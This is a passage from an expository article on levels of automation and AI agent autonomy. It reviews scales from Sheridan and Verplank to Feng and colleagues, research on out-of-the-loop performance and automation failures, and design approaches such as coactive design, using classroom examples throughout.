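These levels describe an agent's pattern of behaviour over a whole job. At level 4, the agent chooses which datasets to analyse without asking, but waits for the user when it needs a password. On the 1978 scale, those two decisions would be at different levels. Johnson and colleagues' objection to applying the old levels to everything a team does also holds here, although a user choosing an agent may well find the overall pattern more useful than a rating for each decision.

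The user does not have to be human. In one of their examples, a person asks a chatbot a medical question, and the chatbot passes it to a second agent with specialist knowledge. The chatbot is then the second agent's user. If the second agent works at level 4 and needs approval, the chatbot may give it, so having an "approver" in this scheme does not guarantee that a human is involved in the decision.

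Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue autonomy certificates, each stating the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given set of tools in a given environment. The developer would submit the agent with evidence that it stays at or below that level. The developer would also have to renew the certificate after a significant change, such as adding a tool that can alter a database.

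One proposed test for finding an agent's level has a user stand by to help. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and if it reaches a chosen success rate, it is at level 5. If it falls short, the user gives approvals in the next round, then advice, and so on until the agent reaches that rate. The agent's level depends on how much help it needed.

This test fits their definition poorly. It works for a capable agent that stops to wait for approval, because that agent can't finish alone and ends up at level 4, as it should. But an agent that never involves anybody is at level 5 by definition, however bad it is at the work. If it gets most tasks wrong, it fails the first round, and later rounds can't help because it doesn't take advice. The test therefore measures both ability and design, which Feng and colleagues set out to separate.

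*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the risk of agents that organisations build for their own use, adopts all five of their levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. It cites J3016 as an example of how a scale can anchor regulation and industry practice. The comparison with cars is limited because all cars do roughly the same job, while agents at the same level may do very different ones. For example, a level 5 agent that has only a calculator can't do much harm.

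*Defining AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes between measuring an agent's autonomy by its performance on tasks, by its own role and by the user's role. The last two are easy to confuse because the same term can describe either role. Level 2 of a 2023 scale by Morris and colleagues is "AI as a consultant", meaning the AI does substantial work but only when a person calls on it. At level 3 of Feng and colleagues' scale, the user is the consultant and the agent takes the initiative.

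*An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) sets out five levels, AL0 to AL4, based on four kinds of authority that people and AI may hold, and matches each level to a range on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. But if the four kinds of authority can vary separately, a single AL number leaves out the same sort of detail that led Parasuraman and colleagues to use a profile.

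### What each scale ranks

A higher level means something different on each of these scales.

| Scale | Levels | What increases with the level | What one rating covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank, 1978 | 10 | The computer's part in a decision, then its freedom to act without consent and without reporting | One decision |
| Endsley and Kaber, 1999 | 10 | The computer's share of four roles | One task |
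| Parasuraman and colleagues, 2000 | A range from manual to automatic for each of four stages | The machine's part in that stage | One stage; four ratings make a system's profile |
| SAE J3016, 2014 | 6 | How much of the driving, watching and taking over the car does, then where it can do it | One driving feature |
| Feng and colleagues, 2025 | 5 | How far the agent is designed to work without its user | One agent with given tools, in a given environment |
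| *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering*, 2026 | 5 | The authority that AI holds | One way of dividing software work between people and AI |

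## What happens to people as more is automated?

As a machine takes over more of a task, people usually get better results while it works but often cope worse once it fails. Researchers separately measure routine performance, which is how well the person and the machine do together while the automation works, and failure performance, which is how well the person does once it has failed.

A teacher whose software has picked every maths problem since September may run smoother lessons than a colleague who picks them herself. But if the software fails in March, the teacher who relied on it has to pick the next problem for thirty pupils whose recent work she has hardly seen.

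### Bainbridge's ironies

The best-known explanation of why people cope badly is in *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper about operators in industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, used "irony" to mean a result that is the direct opposite of what one might expect. Designers automate a plant because they regard its operators as unreliable. But designers make mistakes too, and they leave the operators an arbitrary collection of tasks that they can't work out how to automate. These usually include two difficult ones, watching the automation and taking over when it goes wrong.

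Taking over manual control requires skill. Experienced operators bring a process's output to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while beginners overshoot, correct and overshoot again. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine may have become a beginner. The process is also probably already malfunctioning when the operator takes over, so they can't easily tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction.

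Knowledge fades in a similar way. Operators also need time to understand the current situation. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over from a computer within a minute starts without that understanding. Bainbridge also worried that the people watching the automated plants of 1983, who had once run them by hand, would be succeeded by operators who had never had that practice.

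Watching an automated system is also hard, because experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can replace the human monitor, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm breaks. Some plants made operators log readings, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

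Even an attentive operator may be unable to check a computer that makes decisions faster, and from more information, than a person can. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. HindSight (2024), an aviation safety magazine, reports that airline dispatchers increasingly rely on neural networks for flight plans that account for wind, aircraft weight, traffic, crew hours and passengers' connections. The dispatchers can see the plan but very little of how the program arrived at it.

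Bainbridge suggested several remedies, most of which had drawbacks. Operators could run the plant by hand for a short part of each shift, if the plant allowed it. They could practise on a simulator, but it could not prepare them for faults that nobody had foreseen. Bainbridge also suggested that automation should fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a fault can hide it until it is too large to control. Limiting the computer to assisting operators is not always safe either. In one study Bainbridge cited, a computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions and had to check the computer as well.

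The final irony was that the most successful systems, which rarely need anybody to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) argue that the engineers' remedies of training, procedures, design and further automation can also increase the problem they are supposed to solve.

*Ironies of Automation* is an argument supported by examples, and part of it is hard to test. Bainbridge described skills that fade over years, while most experiments on automation last a few hours. They can show whether people stop paying attention or lose track of a situation, but they provide little evidence about what happens to an expert who has not practised since the task was automated.

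### Out of the loop

Bainbridge's operators had trouble noticing failures and taking over, which is known as the out-of-the-loop problem. Researchers usually attribute it to fading skill, complacency (checking a machine too little because it has been reliable) and a loss of situation awareness. A teacher with good situation awareness sees that a pupil has stopped answering, understands that he is stuck on common denominators, and expects him to start guessing. If she has only been watching a progress bar, she may notice that he has stopped but not know why.

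In 1995 Endsley and Kiris tested this with a navigation task and an expert system, a program that makes recommendations from rules based on human expertise. They varied how much control people kept, and then the expert system failed. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and how much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. The most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. People who read a recommended route don't have to consider the alternatives, as they would if they worked out the route themselves.

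The experiment encouraged the view that an intermediate level of automation is best, because it helps people while keeping them involved. But a later experiment by Endsley and Kaber complicated this. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports how 30 people did in a simulated control task at various levels of the taxonomy with four roles. The automation failed several times. The results depended on which role the computer had:

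| What the computer did | Result |
|---|---|
| Carried out the actions | The largest gain in routine performance, but worse recovery after a failure |
| Selected an option | Lower workload and higher situation awareness, but only slightly better performance |
| Generated options jointly with the person | Worse performance than when either generated them alone |

Awareness doesn't always fall as automation rises. In the second row, people handed over the decision and understood the situation better, perhaps because they had more time to look around. The third row suggests a risk in sharing control. A teacher who has to read the software's list of problems while writing her own may do worse than if she had only one list.

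Automating one task can also affect the tasks that people still do themselves. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (Hancock, 2013) describes an experiment in which 12 professional pilots flew a simulator, watched a panel of lights and gauges, and searched for targets on the ground. Under full automation, the computer found and identified each target and released the weapon, while under partial automation the pilot still decided whether to release it. The pilots always flew the simulator and watched the panel themselves.

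The pilots responded to the panel faster under partial automation, although it left them more to do. Hancock had expected full automation to be a strain because the pilots were responsible for a weapon they didn't control. The result fits that idea, but the pilots may instead have been slower under full automation because they were keeping count of targets. Hancock had told them that after the fully automated run he would ask how many the system had correctly destroyed.

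### Eighteen experiments combined

Single experiments on this question are small and disagree with each other. A 2014 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier studies, combined 18 of them and found that more automation gives better results while it works and worse ones when it fails. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the meta-analysis, call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

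To combine experiments on aircraft, factories and drones, the analysts needed a common measure of how much was automated. They ranked systems by degree of automation, which is higher when the level is higher, when more of the four stages of a task are automated, and when those stages come later. Software that recommends a treatment therefore has a higher degree of automation than software that only gives a diagnosis, and software that also sets the pump has a higher degree still.

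Within each experiment, manual work was ranked 0, the least automated of the other conditions 1, and so on. The two hospitals with different profiles could not be ranked this way, but none of the 18 experiments compared systems like those.

They then calculated Kendall's tau, a number between −1 and +1 that shows how closely two rankings agree. Suppose an experiment compares three aids, A, B and C, where A is the least automated and C the most. The aids form three pairs: A and B, A and C, and B and C. If performance is better with the more automated aid in every pair, tau is +1. If it is better in two pairs and worse in the third, tau is (2 − 1) / 3, or +0.33. If it is worse in every pair, tau is −1.

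Two conditions counted as tied unless the original experiment found a statistically significant difference between them. Suppose people cope equally well after losing A or B but significantly worse after losing C. Two pairs then count against automation, none counts for it, and one is tied. The usual correction for ties divides the difference, −2, by the square root of the total number of pairs times the number of untied pairs, so tau is −2 / √(3 × 2), or −0.82.

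The table shows the averages across experiments. The last column gives the probability that, if automation had no effect, the average would be at least this far from zero in the expected direction.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 | Below 0.001 |
| Failure performance | 9 | −0.34 | 0.031 |
| Subjective workload | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |
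| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |

The most consistent result is that automation improves routine performance. Only one of the 16 experiments found that routine performance fell as automation rose, and three found no relation. Results for the other measures are less consistent. Situation awareness fell in five experiments, stayed the same in four and rose in two, including Endsley and Kaber's from 1999. People reported less workload in six experiments, more in two and no change in four.

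The analysts tested each average only in the direction they had predicted. Testing in both directions would have doubled the probabilities, and only the one for routine performance would have stayed below the customary limit of 0.05. A one-directional test is defensible because the analysts made their prediction beforehand, after decades of experience with automation. But it means the evidence for automation's harms is much weaker than the evidence for its benefits.

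Tau also does not measure the size of an effect, so an average of −0.34 does not mean that performance drops by 34%. A significant difference of one second counts as much as one of ten minutes, and an experiment with too few people to detect a difference produces a tie. The analysts had to use this method because the original papers rarely reported effect sizes.

They concluded that no medium degree of automation is best in general. Each increase in automation seemed to bring some benefit in routine operation and some added risk after a failure, so a designer who wants more of the benefit has to accept more risk.

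### The step from analysing to selecting

The meta-analysis also proposed that the most important step is from automation that only gathers or analyses information to automation that also helps to select an action. In the six experiments that compared the two, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for failure performance, which is far worse than the −0.34 for all the experiments. The analysts suggested that choosing an action keeps people aware of the situation, much as people remember words better when they have produced them than when they have only read them.

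On this account, a designer worried about failures could let software diagnose a pupil's mistakes but should be wary of letting it recommend the next problem. This advice depends on the −0.90, which isn't solid because only two of the six experiments contributed to it, and the same three researchers in Berlin ran both. Tau for failure performance was −0.82 in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) and −1 in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids in States of Sleep Loss* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2011). Their average is −0.91, which matches the published figure apart from rounding.

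Manzey and colleagues had 56 engineering students look after a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something went wrong, such as a leaking valve, they had to find the fault, order the right repair and keep the oxygen and pressure steady in the meantime. One group always worked alone, while the others had one of three aids:

| Aid | What it did |
|---|---|
| Information analysis | Diagnosed the fault |
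| Action selection | Diagnosed the fault and listed the actions to take |
| Action implementation | Diagnosed the fault, listed the actions and carried them out once the student confirmed |

After a day of training, the students worked through five 40-minute blocks. They worked by hand in the first and last blocks, and each of the three groups used its own aid in the middle three. The students diagnosed between 81% and 87% of faults correctly in the first block, and almost all of them with any of the aids. Those with the most automated aid took 21 seconds to find a fault, compared with about 28 for the other two groups.

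Performance suffered little when the aids were taken away. Students who had used either of the less automated aids kept the oxygen within limits better in the last block than in the first, presumably because they had practised. Those who had used the most automated aid did slightly worse than in the first block. The groups did not differ in how many faults they diagnosed correctly or how quickly they found them.

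The first two aids tied and only the third showed a loss, which gives a tau of −0.82. The experiment therefore found no harm in going from analysing information to selecting an action, but it did find harm when the aid also carried out the actions. Endsley and Kaber likewise found that people recovered worse after a failure if the computer had been carrying out the actions.

Reichenbach and colleagues studied aids of this kind in sleep-deprived people. A single significant difference between two conditions is enough to produce even a tau of −1, so the −0.90 is too weak a basis for a rule about where automation should stop. It is still reasonable to suspect that people who no longer choose actions become worse at choosing them, but these experiments don't establish it.

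### Following wrong advice

A machine can also fail by giving wrong advice while it appears to work normally. In the Berlin experiment, each aid gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one at the end of the fourth block. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 accepted the wrong diagnosis and ordered the wrong repair. Of the 14 who worked alone, 13 identified the same fault correctly.

The degree of automation made no significant difference to how many students the wrong diagnosis misled. It misled 43% of those whose aid only diagnosed, 50% of those whose aid also listed actions and 36% of those whose aid carried them out. With 14 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference, but the share misled didn't rise with the degree of automation.

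Complacency was only part of the explanation. The researchers had warned the students that the aid was imperfect and told them to check its diagnoses. Of the 18 who followed the wrong advice, 11 had opened all the readings they needed to see that it was wrong. They had spent less time on each reading than the students who caught the mistake. Manzey and colleagues compare some of these errors to looking without seeing. So a button that makes a teacher open a pupil's answers before approving the next problem would not guarantee that she takes them in.

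An earlier experiment by Sarter and Schroeder, which Manzey and colleagues describe, did find that the degree of automation mattered. Pilots had to deal with ice on the wings or the tail, which require different responses. One aid showed them where the ice was, and another also recommended what to do. Both aids helped when they were right, but pilots given wrong information did worse than with no aid, especially if the aid had also recommended a response. Many followed the advice even though they could feel from the aircraft's movement that it didn't fit.

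### Two minutes against an hour

Whether a routine benefit outweighs the harm from failures depends on how often failures happen. Suppose software plans each pupil's maths practice for the week, saving the teacher two minutes per plan. Occasionally a plan is badly wrong for the pupil, and the teacher needs an hour to find the mistake and repair the damage.

If the software fails once in 100 plans, it saves her 198 minutes on the other 99 and costs her 60, a net gain of 138 minutes. If it fails five times, it saves 190 minutes and costs 300, so she would have been better off without it. She breaks even when the savings equal the losses. With a failure rate of p, that means:

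2 × (1 − p) = 60 × p

The solution is p = 2/62, or about 3.2%. She breaks even at one failure in 31 plans, because the 30 good plans together save an hour and the bad one loses an hour.

Now suppose a more automated version saves the teacher three minutes per plan because she no longer reads the plans before they go out. Its mistakes therefore last longer, and she loses two hours to each one. The table shows the minutes she gains or loses over 100 plans.

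| Failures per 100 plans | Less automated version | More automated version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +138 | +177 |
| 2 | +76 | +54 |
| 3 | +14 | −69 |

The more automated version saves time over planning by hand until its failure rate reaches about 2.4%, but above about 1.6% the less automated version saves more. At two failures per 100 plans, a school that compared the more automated version only with planning by hand would be satisfied, and would not discover that it could save more time with the less automated one.

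The meta-analysis doesn't provide the numbers for this calculation, because tau gives the direction of an effect but not its size in minutes. How bad a failure is may also depend on how often failures happen. If Bainbridge was right, a person who takes over once a year is less practised than one who takes over every week, so making failures rarer would also make each one worse. An average in minutes is also a poor guide where a failure can kill somebody.

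### A nuclear control room

The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments, and most of the tasks were simplified. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning had already questioned whether such data were suitable for decisions about complex work. In their 2020 study, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a simulator of a whole nuclear power plant.

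The crews tested the plant's pressure relief valves, either by hand or with one of three versions of a computerised procedure system, each with a different degree of automation. In every run, one valve failed to close. The procedure system then could not continue, because its next step required a closed valve, and the crew had to work out that they could shut another valve in the same line. The stuck valve caused trouble again later in the run, first when a disturbance activated the relief system and then when the reactor shut down automatically.

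The crews handled the stuck valve no worse when more was automated, contrary to what the lumberjack effect predicts. They reported no difference in workload, and their situation awareness rose with the degree of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model was of little use to designers of complex systems.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not tested the model properly. Their main objection was that the model is about what happens when the aid itself breaks down or gives wrong advice, whereas in the experiment a valve failed and the procedure system kept working. A working aid might well help people deal with a broken valve. The study also did not measure routine performance, so it couldn't show a trade-off between routine and failure performance. And with only eight crews, it might have missed a real difference.

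They also doubted the measure of awareness. After each run, the operators rated how important various readings were, and the researchers compared their answers with those of experts. But an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. However, according to *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a set of slides by Jamieson and Skraaning on their studies, the operators themselves reported more out-of-the-loop difficulties and poorer cooperation with the automation as its degree increased. Both effects were statistically significant.

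The strength of the objection about the valve depends on where the automation ends. To the crew, a procedure system that stops halfway has failed, whatever the reason. Jamieson and Skraaning answered the objection about numbers by adding data from two more test scenarios, and again found no effect on response time or task performance. The objection about awareness is harder to answer, because knowing in general which readings matter is different from following them as they change. The lack of the routine measure is a clear gap.

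An earlier experiment by the same research programme partly fills that gap. According to the slides, automated procedures in a French nuclear simulator improved routine performance but had no effect on performance during failures, awareness or workload. Most participants were engineers who worked alone, so the test was less realistic than the one with licensed crews.

The slides list six studies in complex settings, none of which shows the predicted loss when people had to take over. In one of them, the icing experiment, professional pilots in a realistic simulator did worse when the aid was wrong, especially when it had recommended an action. The slides record only the aid's benefit in routine use, because the aid gave bad advice instead of breaking down. If bad advice counts as a failure, at least one realistic study supports the lumberjack effect.

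Accident records also suggest that experts can fall out of the loop. In a review of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents involving automation, 58% included this kind of loss of awareness. But the review can't show how many other accidents the same automation prevented, or whether less automation would have been safer. The review confirms that the problem exists outside the laboratory, but not that each further step of automation makes it worse.

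### What counts as a failure?

The argument about the valve led Skraaning and Jamieson to propose a classification of automation failures, and in 2024 a journal published it with fifteen commentaries. They complained that experiments nearly always used one kind of failure, in which a function suddenly stops for no apparent reason. All three main kinds in their classification could occur in software that picks maths problems.

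| Kind of failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Elementary: part of the automation breaks | The program crashes and no new problems appear |
| Systemic: the automation depends on something else that goes wrong | A pupil's older sister does his homework, so the program sets him work that is far too hard |
| Interaction breakdown: the design misleads the person | The program has switched to revision without making this clear, and the teacher thinks the pupil has fallen behind |

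The teacher notices a crash at once, so the outcome depends only on how well she can take over. When the sister does the homework, everything on the screen looks normal, and the teacher may not realise for weeks that she needs to take over. The meta-analysis defined failure performance as how well people did by hand after a complete breakdown. Its average of −0.34 is therefore weak evidence of how a higher degree of automation affects the chance of noticing a less obvious failure.

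Several commentators wanted to go further. Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, proposed four classes of failure based on how people and automation interact. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, argued for looking at whole systems of several people and machines. In a school, such a system would include the pupil, the sister, the teacher and the program. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, discussed the limits of the idea of automation failure as the boundaries of the system expand.

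Skraaning and Jamieson opposed widening the term to cover every bad outcome, because nobody could then test it. An experimenter can make a sensor give false readings and measure how long people take to notice. A failure that involves a company's training, staffing and software at once is much harder to reproduce in an experiment.

The exchange did produce some agreement that experiments need more realistic failures. One of the commentaries sorted 93 driving studies by the kind of failure they used and found only two that had tested a systemic one. Laboratory failures also tend to come at random, so participants can learn how often the automation fails but not when to expect a failure. At work, people often learn which conditions cause trouble. Similarly, a driver who knows that a car stops detecting lane markings in low sun can be ready to steer on a winter afternoon.

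## Can a level tell a designer what to automate?

A level of automation describes how a designer has divided a decision between a person and a machine, but not the reason for that division. In *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan mentions critics who complained that the 1978 scale offered no design guidance, and answers that such guidance "was never intended in the original paper".

Researchers and designers looked to the levels for guidance anyway, and in 2018 a journal published a special issue on the problem. It opened with a paper by David Kaber, according to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*. Kaber, who had devised the taxonomy of four roles with Endsley, admitted that experiments on the levels had given conflicting results but wanted to refine them and keep using them, while some of the replies were harsher.

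### The work that remains

*MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (Dekker and Woods, 2002), which predates the special issue, criticised lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at", such as the Fitts list. A designer who works from such a list assumes that a machine can take over one function without changing the rest of the work. Dekker and Woods argued that automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines, so a count of who does what misses automation's main effect.

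Suppose a teacher chooses her pupils' next problems herself. To choose well, she reads their answers, and while reading them she notices that half the class is adding the denominators. If software takes over only this task, she has less reason to read the answers and may miss the mistake. She also has new work, such as keeping the software's topics in step with her lessons and explaining to a parent why it has set the same kind of problem four times.

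This is a reason not to treat choosing a level as simply removing a task from the teacher's day. "Level 7" is still an accurate description of software that picks a problem, sends it and tells her afterwards. Parasuraman and colleagues stated in their 2000 paper that their model does not prescribe what to automate, and they wanted designers to consider the effects on people before choosing a profile of levels. But designers have to predict those effects, so this defence of the model depends on how accurate their predictions are.

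### Levels as a roadmap

The American armed services planned uncrewed vehicles around levels of autonomy. Their roadmaps, described in the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), used the computer functions needed for each level as milestones. The Board, which advises the Secretary of Defense, called studies of such levels "counter-productive" because they focused attention on the computer rather than on its collaboration with the operator.

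The roadmaps treated the levels as steps of increasing difficulty and assumed that a vehicle would stay at one level for a whole mission. But a drone may operate at several levels in one flight, taking off by itself, flying a route its operator has approved, and sending back pictures for a person to interpret. According to the Board, designs based on the roadmaps left gaps that the services had to fill with extra staff.

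The Board proposed that designers look at who makes each decision, at what point in the mission, and what they give up by automating it. Looking at who makes the decisions showed that most automation served the pilots and sensor operators of single vehicles, while commanders often assigned dozens of aircraft to dozens of targets largely by hand. Software is good at that kind of planning, but designers who only rated the vehicle would miss the opportunity to automate it.

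The Board regarded the original scale as a vocabulary for describing how a person and a machine were interacting at a given moment, and did not blame it. The Board's complaint about attention to the computer does apply to the short list of 2000, which has no column for the human, but other scales avoid the problem. *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction* (Endsley, 2018), a talk about combining people with autonomous systems, used a five-level scale for vehicles on which level 2 reads "Human must Monitor & Intervene". A designer can learn from this label that the person has a job to do, but not whether anyone could do it for eight hours.

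### What falls between the steps

Christopher Miller objected in the same exchange that dividing a continuum into steps loses information. Suppose software assigns problems to pupils automatically but refers uncertain choices to their teacher. If it refers one choice in a hundred, she will hardly notice, but if it refers ninety, she will have little time for anything else. The 1978 scale has a level for software that refers every choice and a level for software that refers none, but no level for software that refers only some.

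Any classification loses some information, but the loss may not matter. A driver mainly needs to know whether they must watch the road, which is clearer from the line between levels 2 and 3 of J3016 than it would be from a detailed account of the steering. Discrete levels work well where a person's duty changes abruptly, but badly for the teacher, whose workload rises gradually with every extra request.

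The trouble is worse when the automated features have no single order. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a 2013 report by a working group on flight automation, which found that several airlines had first defined levels for their pilots as a simple hierarchy, then concluded from experience that the hierarchy did not exist. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features in different combinations, so the airlines rewrote their policies to let pilots choose whichever combination suited the situation. The levels failed even to describe the cockpit as a whole, though each feature might still have a level of its own.

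### Too little prediction

Jamieson and Skraaning mainly object that the levels predict too little about human performance to guide design. They quote Price, who wrote in 1985 that methods for allocating functions would need large amounts of data on human performance that "do not now exist, and they probably never will". More than thirty years later, they thought Price had been right.

They also looked again at the four experiments in the meta-analysis whose participants were military personnel, air traffic controllers or airline pilots rather than students. For routine performance, the values of tau in these four were −0.82, 0, 0 and +1, an average of about +0.05, compared with +0.51 for all the experiments that measured it. Four results that differ so widely can't show that automation has no effect on experts, but they give a control-room designer little to rely on.

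Jamieson and Skraaning report that Kaber defended the levels as handy and said researchers have nothing better to offer designers. He proposed making the levels more detailed. In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods*, Kaber (2019) says researchers should describe how people respond to various levels, then use those descriptions to build detailed frameworks for design. His example was a more specific version of the SAE levels for cars.

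More detail requires more data, however. If each of the four stages of automation has three levels, there are 81 possible profiles (3 × 3 × 3 × 3). An experiment with 20 people per profile would need 1,620 people and cover only one task. With five levels per stage, there are 625 profiles, and the experiment would need 12,500 people. Researchers could skip most profiles if they could estimate the results from neighbouring ones, but such estimates can be wrong. In Endsley and Kaber's experiment, people and computers working together generated options less well than either did alone, so averaging the two separate results would have overestimated their joint performance.

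Unlike Kaber, Wickens (2017) argued in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* that the model of trade-offs between routine and failure performance could address some of the concerns about design if researchers simplified it in some ways and elaborated it in others. Even a simple model can help a designer. If a higher degree of automation tends to make failures worse, the designer knows to test what happens when the automation fails, even without knowing how much worse it will be. But that isn't enough to decide whether the software should recommend one problem or three.

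Engineers have also tried the levels and found them unhelpful. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a software architect from the oilfield company Schlumberger said that a technical group had been studying the levels for five or six meetings. He asked whether anybody present found them useful, and nobody did. When Jamieson, who was in the audience, asked whether he had understood correctly, the architect replied that the levels were an abstraction that was not "fit for purpose" for designing drilling automation.

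Jamieson and Skraaning had a similar experience when they worked on highly automated nuclear plants. They needed to know whether operators should deal with many separate automated agents or with a single one that represented them all, and whether one operator should communicate with it privately or in front of the whole crew. They found no useful guidance in research on levels. They also rejected the argument that designers should keep the levels until somebody offers a replacement, because the lack of an alternative doesn't make a model's predictions any better. Their criticism is fair when the levels are used to predict performance, but people can still use them as a vocabulary for describing what they have built.

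### Coactive design

Dekker and Woods wanted designers to ask a different question about people and machines: "How do we make them get along together?" *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) is a detailed attempt to answer that question for robots. Its method starts from the ways a person and a machine depend on each other during a task. Some of these dependencies are unavoidable, as when a robot can't open a door. Others are optional, as when one partner warns the other about a step.

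For each form of dependence that designers decide to support, they work out what the partners need from each other:

| Requirement | Meaning | A robot that is unsure about an obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Observability | Each can see the relevant parts of the other's state and knowledge | The operator sees a picture of the obstacle |
| Predictability | Each can anticipate the other well enough to plan around it | The operator can rely on the robot to ask before it goes on |
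| Directability | Each can influence what the other does | The operator's yes or no decides whether the robot drives through |

The example in the last column comes from an earlier system by Terrence Fong, in which the robot made its own decision if the operator didn't answer in time. The requirements apply in both directions, so the machine may also need information about the person. Meeting one requirement can create another. A blind person who gets a guide dog has help navigating but now needs a way to tell the dog where to go.

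### Walking to a hose

Johnson and colleagues used the method in a 2013 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Teams remotely controlled a simulated humanoid robot, which in one task had to walk to a hose, pick it up and attach it to a tap.

Software planned the robot's footsteps. On the 1978 scale, a designer could put this at level 5 if the operator had to approve the plan, or at level 7 if the robot set off without approval and reported what it had done. The designer couldn't tell from either level that the robot was unable to recognise a hose. The operator could recognise it easily on the video, so the team gave the operator a virtual hose to drag onto the real one in a 3D model of the scene. The software used the virtual hose's position to plan the steps. When the robot misjudged its own position, the virtual hose drifted away from the real one, and the operator could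 see this and drag it back. In five runs, the operator made 34 such corrections.

But the operator could do little to help the robot balance as it took the steps, because signals were delayed by at least half a second. The team therefore had to make the robot walk reliably without help, and put a great deal of work into that.

Their interdependence table brings such differences out. It breaks a task into parts, lists what each part requires, and uses colours to rate how well one partner can do it and how much the other could help. This simplified version uses words instead of colours and adds what the team built:

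| Part of the task | Robot | Operator | What the team built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising the hose | Can't do it | Can do it from the video | A virtual hose to drag into place |
| Planning the footsteps | Can do it once it knows where the hose is | Can supply the position | The same virtual hose, as input to the planner |
| Taking the steps | Has to do it alone | Can't help because of the delay | A reliable walking program |
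| Positioning the hand | Can do it, but not every time | Can do it, but not every time | A virtual arm that turns red if the real one can't reach |
| Checking the grip | Can't do it | Can do it from the right angle | A 3D view from any side |

A level would show who plans the footsteps. The table also shows what the planner needs from the operator, and therefore what has to be on the screen.

The team's attempts to automate picking up the hose show why changing the level may not be enough. They first recorded a successful attempt and replayed it from start to finish, at roughly level 7. This often failed, because the robot couldn't check its own grip and the operator no longer had a chance to. In the next version, which was close to level 5, the robot showed each step before taking it so the operator could check it. But after a bad step, the operator had to abandon the recording and make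 a new one. The version that worked also let the operator change, repeat or skip a step, options that aren't mentioned in any of the ten levels.

The team ran 50 of these recordings during the five hose runs, half of them without any intervention. Eight failed, and the operator recovered from all eight. The virtual arm handled 99% of the commands to the robot's arms, but the team would have failed three of the five runs without the older way of moving each joint separately.

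They came first out of 26 teams, with 52 points to the runner-up's 39. The result doesn't prove that coactive design won the contest, because the teams also differed in their walking software and their operators. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that a creative designer could have invented the same features without the method. A score also doesn't measure how well two partners work together. *Who Is Helping Whom?* paired AI agents with people in the cooking game Overcooked and found that agents known for high scores often failed to get their partners to cooperate.

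Coactive design also needs data. Its ratings of the robot and the operator are a small Fitts list, although they cover one robot and one task, and the team could revise them as the robot improved. The ratings also describe only what the operator can do now. An operator who rarely positions the robot's hand may be worse at it in a year, and a designer would have to notice that and change the rating.

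### Active at any level

Practical guidance can use levels without depending on them. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, included a version of the ten levels in the 2003 edition of its human factors design standard, but many of the standard's rules on automation apply at every level. One rule requires designers to give users an active role through "relevant and meaningful tasks", because people can't stay aware of a system's state by watching passively. The word "meaningful" rules out busywork, such as the logging of readings that Bainbridge criticised.

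Two further rules deal with failure. People must still be able to recover from an emergency or run the system by hand if the automation fails, even after relying on it has weakened their skills. They must also be trained to switch from the automated system to the conventional one. A designer can check both in a simulator without deciding the system's level.

Another rule allows automation only if it improves the system's performance without reducing people's involvement, situation awareness or performance. This rule makes more sense as an aim than as a test. Applied literally, it would forbid almost all automation, because a machine that takes over a function nearly always reduces somebody's involvement in it.

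The FAA uses the levels to set one limit. For tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, it advises that automation should go no further than suggesting a preferred action, which is level 4 on the 2000 list. Once the designer has judged the risk, the level gives a programmer a limit specific enough to follow. Even that limit may allow too much automation, since the aid that did pilots the most harm in the icing experiment stayed within it.

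## What are the six levels of automation for personalised learning?

Adaptive learning technology makes several decisions right after a pupil types an answer. Molenaar's six levels rank how much control over such decisions has passed from the teacher to the software. She set them out in the OECD's *Personalisation of learning* (2021), a chapter on technology that adjusts schoolwork to each learner. A school that wants to limit what its software may do, as the FAA does for risky tasks, first needs to know which decisions the software makes.

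### Detect, diagnose, act

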